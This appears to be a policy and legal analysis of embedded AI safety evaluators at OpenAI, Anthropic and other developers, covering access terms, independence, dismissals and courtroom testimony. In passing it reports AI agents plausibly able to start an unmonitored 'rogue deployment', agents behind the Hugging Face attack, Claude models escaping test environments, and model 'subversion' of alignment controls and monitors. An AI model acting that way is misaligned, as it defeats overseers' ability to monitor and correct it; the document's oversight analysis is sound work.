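In a newsletter on 22 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta repeated his accusation that OpenAI had put growth and speed ahead of safety, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. No court had ruled on the claims by late November, and the remedies reported so far do not include an independent monitor.

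A judge could still appoint a monitor to check that OpenAI obeys an injunction. A federal judge appointed one for Apple in 2013 after finding that it had conspired to raise e-book prices. Apple had to pay the monitor, whom it had not chosen, and soon complained about his fees of more than $1,000 an hour and his demands for interviews. An order appointing a monitor at OpenAI should therefore specify the monitor's fee, what the monitor can access, and how disputes will be resolved.

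Another lawsuit might bring back catastrophic risk, the subject that Judge Gonzalez Rogers excluded. *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*, an article on the Russian trade site Sostav based on MediaPost's reporting, reports that the campaign group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX a few days before California sued OpenAI. The nonprofits reportedly want to halt further AI development on the grounds that the companies cannot adequately control their systems. An expert on catastrophic risk would be addressing the main issue in that case, so the defendants would have to challenge the opinion itself rather than its relevance.

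## Evaluators working inside AI companies

The independent reports that OpenAI cites in its defence came from people who had worked on its premises, under terms it had agreed to. Such terms limit what evaluators can examine, which employees they can question and how much of the result others can read. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations since those of GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023, most of them done in partnership with the developer. METR has repeatedly warned readers not to mistake these limited tests for audits or formal oversight. In 2026, METR began to see more of what happens inside the companies.

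### What four developers showed METR

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw written reasoning. The companies also shared unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the technology was improving. METR assessed each company as a whole and plans to repeat the exercise periodically, so the timing does not depend on product launches. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives the main conclusion, which is that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people knowing.

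METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no editorial control over the public report, according to the announcement reproduced in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR therefore controlled the wording, but a company can still make a conclusion vaguer by withholding facts. For example, if METR had learned that a monitor covered 60% of agents' activity and the company had refused to release the figure, METR might have had to describe the coverage as "incomplete", leaving readers unable to tell whether it was 60% or 99%.

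URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), an automated summary and therefore a weak source, adds that any company could have left at any point and METR would have treated it as never having taken part. If so, the report has the same problem as credit ratings that issuers can suppress, because outsiders would not know whether a fifth company had read its private report and left.

### The first evaluators on site

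In March 2026, METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. Charnock and colleagues report that one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to do similar work at OpenAI.

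CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms under which METR and Redwood reviewed the system. The two researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI computers that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not checked the fixes. A court that wants to rely on this work should therefore ask for the full report and proof of the fixes.

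The investigation of the Hugging Face attack took place the same summer. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported that OpenAI initially allowed two METR researchers and one from Redwood two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. At eight hours a day, the three would have had 144 hours between them, or about 30 seconds for each of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face reconstructed, if they spent no time on interviews.

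The investigators acknowledged in their report that the AI agents they used for much of the reading had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. He also thought researchers lacked good ways to understand what a large group of cooperating agents was trying to do.

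Delegation weakens some findings more than others. The investigators could read any incriminating message an AI agent pointed them to, but they would probably never have known about one it overlooked. A court can therefore put more trust in the report's account of what the attacking agents did than in any suggestion that they did nothing else.

### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that his company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. Ten days later, OpenAI said that outside groups would assess its models during training. *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the company named no partners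 and set no terms of access.

Evaluators had their own views on what the pledges should mean. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model shortly before release is too late. A company may already have used the model internally for months, which is when some of the worst accidents could happen. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to an alarm. A model may also recognise that it is being tested in the final evaluation. Apollo therefore wants access equivalent to an employee's.

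The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group for evaluators, published an open letter on 18 September with more than 100 signatories. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions, which amount to these:

1. The evaluator is independent. It has full editorial control, discloses its conflicts of interest and takes no payment that depends on its findings. No frontier developer owns or governs it, or does other significant business with it.
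2. The developer hosts several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. The evaluator can publish its methods, findings, evidence and terms of access, and can speak directly to the developer's board. The developer may redact only within a set time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
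4. The developer does not retaliate against the evaluator for reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions, and the evaluator's funding would survive them.
5. The evaluator has the same relevant access as senior employees who do comparable work, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff. Exceptions protect the sensitive data of customers and other outsiders.

The letter gives AEF-1 as an example of turning such conditions into standard terms. METR, Transluce and SecureBio adopted it early, and METR used it for its Frontier Risk Report. A lawyer could compare two evaluators' answers to the standard's questions, though the letter says far more work is needed. Several signatories work for evaluators and would benefit from better access and more secure funding, but others, such as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, have no such obvious interest.

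Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, divide the problem into seven design questions. Their answers are more specific than the letter's about timing and about what happens to a finding:

| Design question | What they recommend |
|---|---|
| What should evaluators examine? | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and the models' alignment |
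| How should they gather information? | With the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar work; the developer gives a reason for each refusal |
| How long should they stay? | Continuously |
| When should they investigate? | All the time, with targeted inquiries after serious incidents or major changes |
| What should the contract settle? | Access, security, independence and legal protection, all agreed in advance |
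| What should the public see? | A detailed report at least every quarter, which says whether any redactions are material |
| Who should act on a serious finding? | A named senior employee, then the board or a similar body, and eventually a government agency if they fail to act |

Developers mainly worry that an evaluator will see trade secrets and take them to a competitor. To reduce that risk, they could supervise evaluators, keep them away from unrelated work, restrict what they take out of the building and require a waiting period before they join a rival. However, an engineer may be less candid about a safety problem if a company escort is in the room.

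### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, about two weeks after its pledge. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

OpenAI and the researchers it fired give different reasons for the dismissals. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong or putting anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed he was really fired for warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety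 organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says the breach of trust went beyond what their open letter described, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It also told the Wall Street Journal that the misconduct involved more than sharing information with an outside organisation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers. But those outsiders had not seen the evidence,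 which OpenAI has not published.

Whichever account is true, the dismissals could make OpenAI staff less frank with evaluators. Staff know that three colleagues close to outside researchers lost their jobs, but they do not know exactly which rule the three broke. The Forum's fourth condition protects evaluators from retaliation but does not mention the employees who talk to them. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, protects certain safety employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or suitable people within the company about serious dangers, but it does not list private evaluators among the recipients. Developers could fix part of the problem by giving staff a written rule on what they may tell evaluators.

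The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR the following month, but on narrower terms than METR had proposed.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, the day California sued. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented the agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House accord. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the announcement did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

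Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI looking for "subversion", meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own alignment and controls or those of its successors. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI chooses which employees the team may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI may also withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it because it looks bad.

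METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, whose tools analyse what happens inside a model, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training.

The main differences are these:

| | Apollo | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
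|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff it may interview | Those OpenAI approves | No interview terms reported | Researchers OpenAI approves | No interview terms reported |
| Rule for publishing what staff say | OpenAI formally attests to it, or Apollo establishes it independently | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| What OpenAI may redact | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Confidential information | Confidential information | Confidential information |
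| Who the work is for | OpenAI and the public, through two reports | OpenAI and the public | OpenAI and the public | Mainly OpenAI's own researchers; Goodfire will publish some of what it learns |

The attestation rule places an unusual limit on what Apollo can publish. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that staff ignored a monitor's warnings for a week. Apollo can publish this if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds the unanswered warnings in the logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but cannot repeat what the engineer said.

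OpenAI has a fair argument for the rule, because employees can be mistaken about matters outside their own work. But an outsider who learns only that OpenAI refused to attest to a statement cannot tell whether the employee was mistaken or the statement was true but embarrassing. Suppose 70% of such statements are accurate, and the company attests to half the accurate ones and none of the inaccurate ones. Of every 100 statements, it refuses 35 that are true and 30 that are false, so about 54% of the refused statements are true.

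### The agreements against the five conditions

METR comes closest to the Forum's standard for independence because it takes no payment for its risk assessments. Apollo controls its own conclusions, but it has published joint research with OpenAI on training meant to prevent scheming (a model covertly pursuing its own goals), so it may have to judge methods it worked on with the company. Transluce's leaders signed the Forum's letter, and nothing reported about its agreement breaches the first condition. Goodfire is furthest from the standard. Its tools will serve OpenAI's researchers directly, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An evaluator that might still sell itself to a developer has a strong reason not to offend that developer,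 even after turning down one offer.

OpenAI meets much of the second condition by hosting four organisations with different methods. But all four are studying alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so their work will provide little evidence on whether criminals could use a released model to make a weapon. It is unclear from the reported terms whether the four may compare findings or publish disagreements.

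Apollo comes closest to meeting the third condition. It can publish the limits of its access, the questions it could not answer and the effect of any redactions, an approach it calls "meta-transparency". OpenAI's right to redact "confidential information" may still be broader than the Forum would allow, since a company can call almost any internal record confidential. The published terms for METR, Transluce and Goodfire are weaker, allowing them to release findings after OpenAI has redacted them. None of the four is reported to have direct access to OpenAI's board.

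The fourth condition concerns what happens after an unwelcome finding. No reported term prevents OpenAI from declining to renew any of the four agreements. METR would be best able to continue because it does not need OpenAI's money, though it would lose access to OpenAI's unreleased models. Goodfire would risk losing a customer.

None of the agreements clearly meets the fifth condition. Transluce said at the outset that its access was not comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. Goodfire describes its access as "deep" but gives few details. Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, particular models and set periods. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can in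 many cases approve the individual members of an evaluation team.

### Critics, OpenAI and Apollo

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that nobody had access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She thought interviews were important because employees can tell evaluators what they have missed. Korbak called Altman's September promise an overpromise that OpenAI was quietly abandoning.

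OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Evaluators can ask to interview people not on the approved list, and can request official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, said that the evaluators were getting deep access to the tools and models most important for the claims they were assessing.

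This approach is narrower than one OpenAI described a year earlier. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes independent laboratory work set up as open-ended testing, in which outside teams used their own methods to reach a claim. Apollo now starts from four claims in the agreement: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. A fixed list makes clear what Apollo must establish but leaves less room to investigate anything unexpected.

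The disagreement became public in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was not providing the access it had committed to. He said the company was treating part of one model's training as the full scope of the evaluation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access planned for the start of the work and was trying to influence decisions while the two sides were still negotiating. Chen said the evaluators had OpenAI's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more.

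Neither Chen nor Meinke publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. They may partly have been talking about different periods. OpenAI's announcement divided Apollo's work into two stages, and Chen was defending the initial access, while Meinke was complaining about the whole evaluation.

The scope matters because some of the four claims need much more evidence than others. Apollo may be able to examine one training run in detail to study whether training rewarded subversion. But it would need records from across the company to say that models have never attempted subversion during internal use. Suppose five unrelated attempts were scattered at random across internal use, and Apollo could see a fifth of that use. The chance of missing all five would be 0.8^5, or about 33%. The chance could be higher if OpenAI chose which fifth Apollo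 saw.

Nightingale predicted in a memo that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. That result would be useful if the report explained which records were missing, which Apollo's contract apparently allows. It would resemble the "insufficient evidence" finding that Kalkar and colleagues want every evaluator to be able to make. A judge should not let OpenAI present such a report as clean, or let the company's critics present it as evidence of subversion.

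Mowshowitz's overall view is reasonable. He welcomes the agreements, since no law required them and the evaluators are credible, but thinks they fall well short of what Altman promised. Apollo itself called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights. It matters whether the next agreement gives evaluators more access, because most of the five conditions would remain unmet if the pilot's terms became the industry's permanent standard.

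### What Anthropic and other developers have done

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is the consulting company Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic says embedded evaluators will be able to observe training, speak to staff and examine how it builds and uses models, with access comparable to an employee's.

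Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. The two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. This seems to conflict with the Forum's rule against other significant business between an evaluator and a developer. Accenture could lose many other clients in a scandal, but that risk will offer little protection if the staff who win business from Anthropic also influence the evaluation.

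Anthropic and OpenAI have compromised on different conditions. On paper, Anthropic offers broad access to an evaluator with a serious commercial conflict of interest, while OpenAI offers narrower access to evaluators that mostly look more independent. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would pay their own costs. METR has been investigating incidents in which Claude models escaped from test environments. If a self-funded nonprofit received the access promised to Accenture, the arrangement would come much closer to the Forum's conditions than either company's current one.

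Other developers have made less specific commitments. Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord, and Google and Meta had already given internal models to METR for its Frontier Risk Report. Neither step requires a company to let evaluators work inside it.

### Money, tokens and products

According to NPR, without uniform rules, evaluators face potential conflicts of interest and a lopsided balance of power with the companies they assess. METR takes no fees for its risk assessments, but it uses free access and tokens from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If a developer withdrew them, METR would have to pay for some of its everyday work or do less of it. A court should ask METR what the tokens would have cost, just as it would ask another expert about fees.

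Apollo also has commercial interests, as its website promotes a monitoring product called Watcher. If frontier developers buy it in large amounts, Apollo has the kind of business relationship that the Forum's first condition rules out. If most customers are other companies, the income could make Apollo less dependent on developers. Infobae describes Apollo as hired by OpenAI but doesn't give the fee. Before relying on Apollo's findings, a judge would want to know the fee and whether OpenAI buys Watcher.

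### From evaluator to witness

A court or regulator will eventually want to hear from an evaluator who has worked inside an AI company. The evaluator could appear as a witness of fact, describing what they tested and saw, or as an expert, giving an opinion on what it means.

A confidentiality agreement does not normally defeat a subpoena, so it is unlikely to spare the evaluator from giving evidence, although a judge can restrict who sees that evidence. In US federal courts, Rule 45 lets a judge excuse experts whom nobody has hired for the case from giving their opinions, but only if the opinion does not describe the specific events in dispute and comes from a study that no party requested. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack would struggle to meet either condition, since they studied the events in dispute with OpenAI's cooperation. California brought its case in a state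 court, which follows its own procedure rather than Rule 45.

A developer might try to keep an investigation secret by having its lawyers commission it. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, the security company Mandiant investigated under an agreement signed by a law firm. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia still ordered the bank to hand over Mandiant's report, because the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons anyway. Routine embedded evaluations would be even harder to keep secret. An investigation that lawyers commissioned purely to prepare for a lawsuit would have a better chance, so developers may use this approach for the most important incidents.

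Apollo's contract limits what it may publish, but a court could still order Apollo's staff to testify about their interviews with employees. Federal courts usually treat an employee's statement about their own job as the company's statement, which avoids the hearsay objection. California's rule is narrower and generally requires that the company authorised the person to speak for it, so the engineer who mentioned the ignored warnings might have to testify in person.

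Past work inside the company can help or hurt an expert's credibility. An evaluator who published an opinion before the lawsuit cannot have invented it for the client. When the *Daubert* case returned to a lower court in 1995, the judges gave weight to whether experts' testimony grew out of research they had done independently of the litigation. But a published opinion gives the expert a reputation to defend. Someone who signed the Forum's letter has said publicly what access a credible evaluation needs, and can expect opposing counsel to quote the letter in cross-examination if they relied on less access.

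An embedded evaluator that still needs the developer's cooperation would have an obvious interest in supporting the developer's case when testifying for it. If the evaluator testified for the other side, the developer could try to have it disqualified. American courts may exclude an expert who received confidential information from the opposing party, if that party reasonably believed it had a confidential relationship with the expert. Embedded evaluators will often meet both conditions.

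Regulators have more flexibility because they can use an evaluator for one task and exclude it from another. METR already gives technical help to the European AI Office. The Office could reasonably ask METR how to design a test for OpenAI's monitoring, then appoint a different organisation to judge whether OpenAI passed.

Working papers could be the most practical obstacle. If the evaluator's notes and test logs remain on the developer's computers, the evaluator may have to testify from memory while the developer's lawyers have the files. Charnock and colleagues recommend clear procedures for disclosure that the law compels. One such clause might read:

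> If a court or regulator orders the evaluator to give evidence, the evaluator will tell the developer within two business days, unless the order forbids it. The developer may ask for limits on who sees its secrets, but will not ask the evaluator to refuse the order. The developer will keep the evaluator's notes, test logs and unredacted reports, and a copy of every model version tested, for seven years. It will let the evaluator consult them before testifying.

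Developers can argue against making such testimony too easy. If everything an evaluator learns can end up in a lawsuit, a company has a reason to show evaluators less, and its lawyers will tell staff to say little. American aviation law contains a compromise. When injured passengers sue for damages after a crash, they cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause as evidence. They can generally use the factual material its investigators collected, and the investigators can testify about what they observed but cannot give opinions.

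Courts could treat embedded evaluators in much the same way without a new law. The evaluator would explain the tests, the records and the gaps as a witness of fact. Experts with no past relationship with the developer would receive the same files and give expert opinions. The evaluator would be under less pressure to defend or retract an earlier conclusion, and the judge would still learn what happened from someone who had been inside the company.
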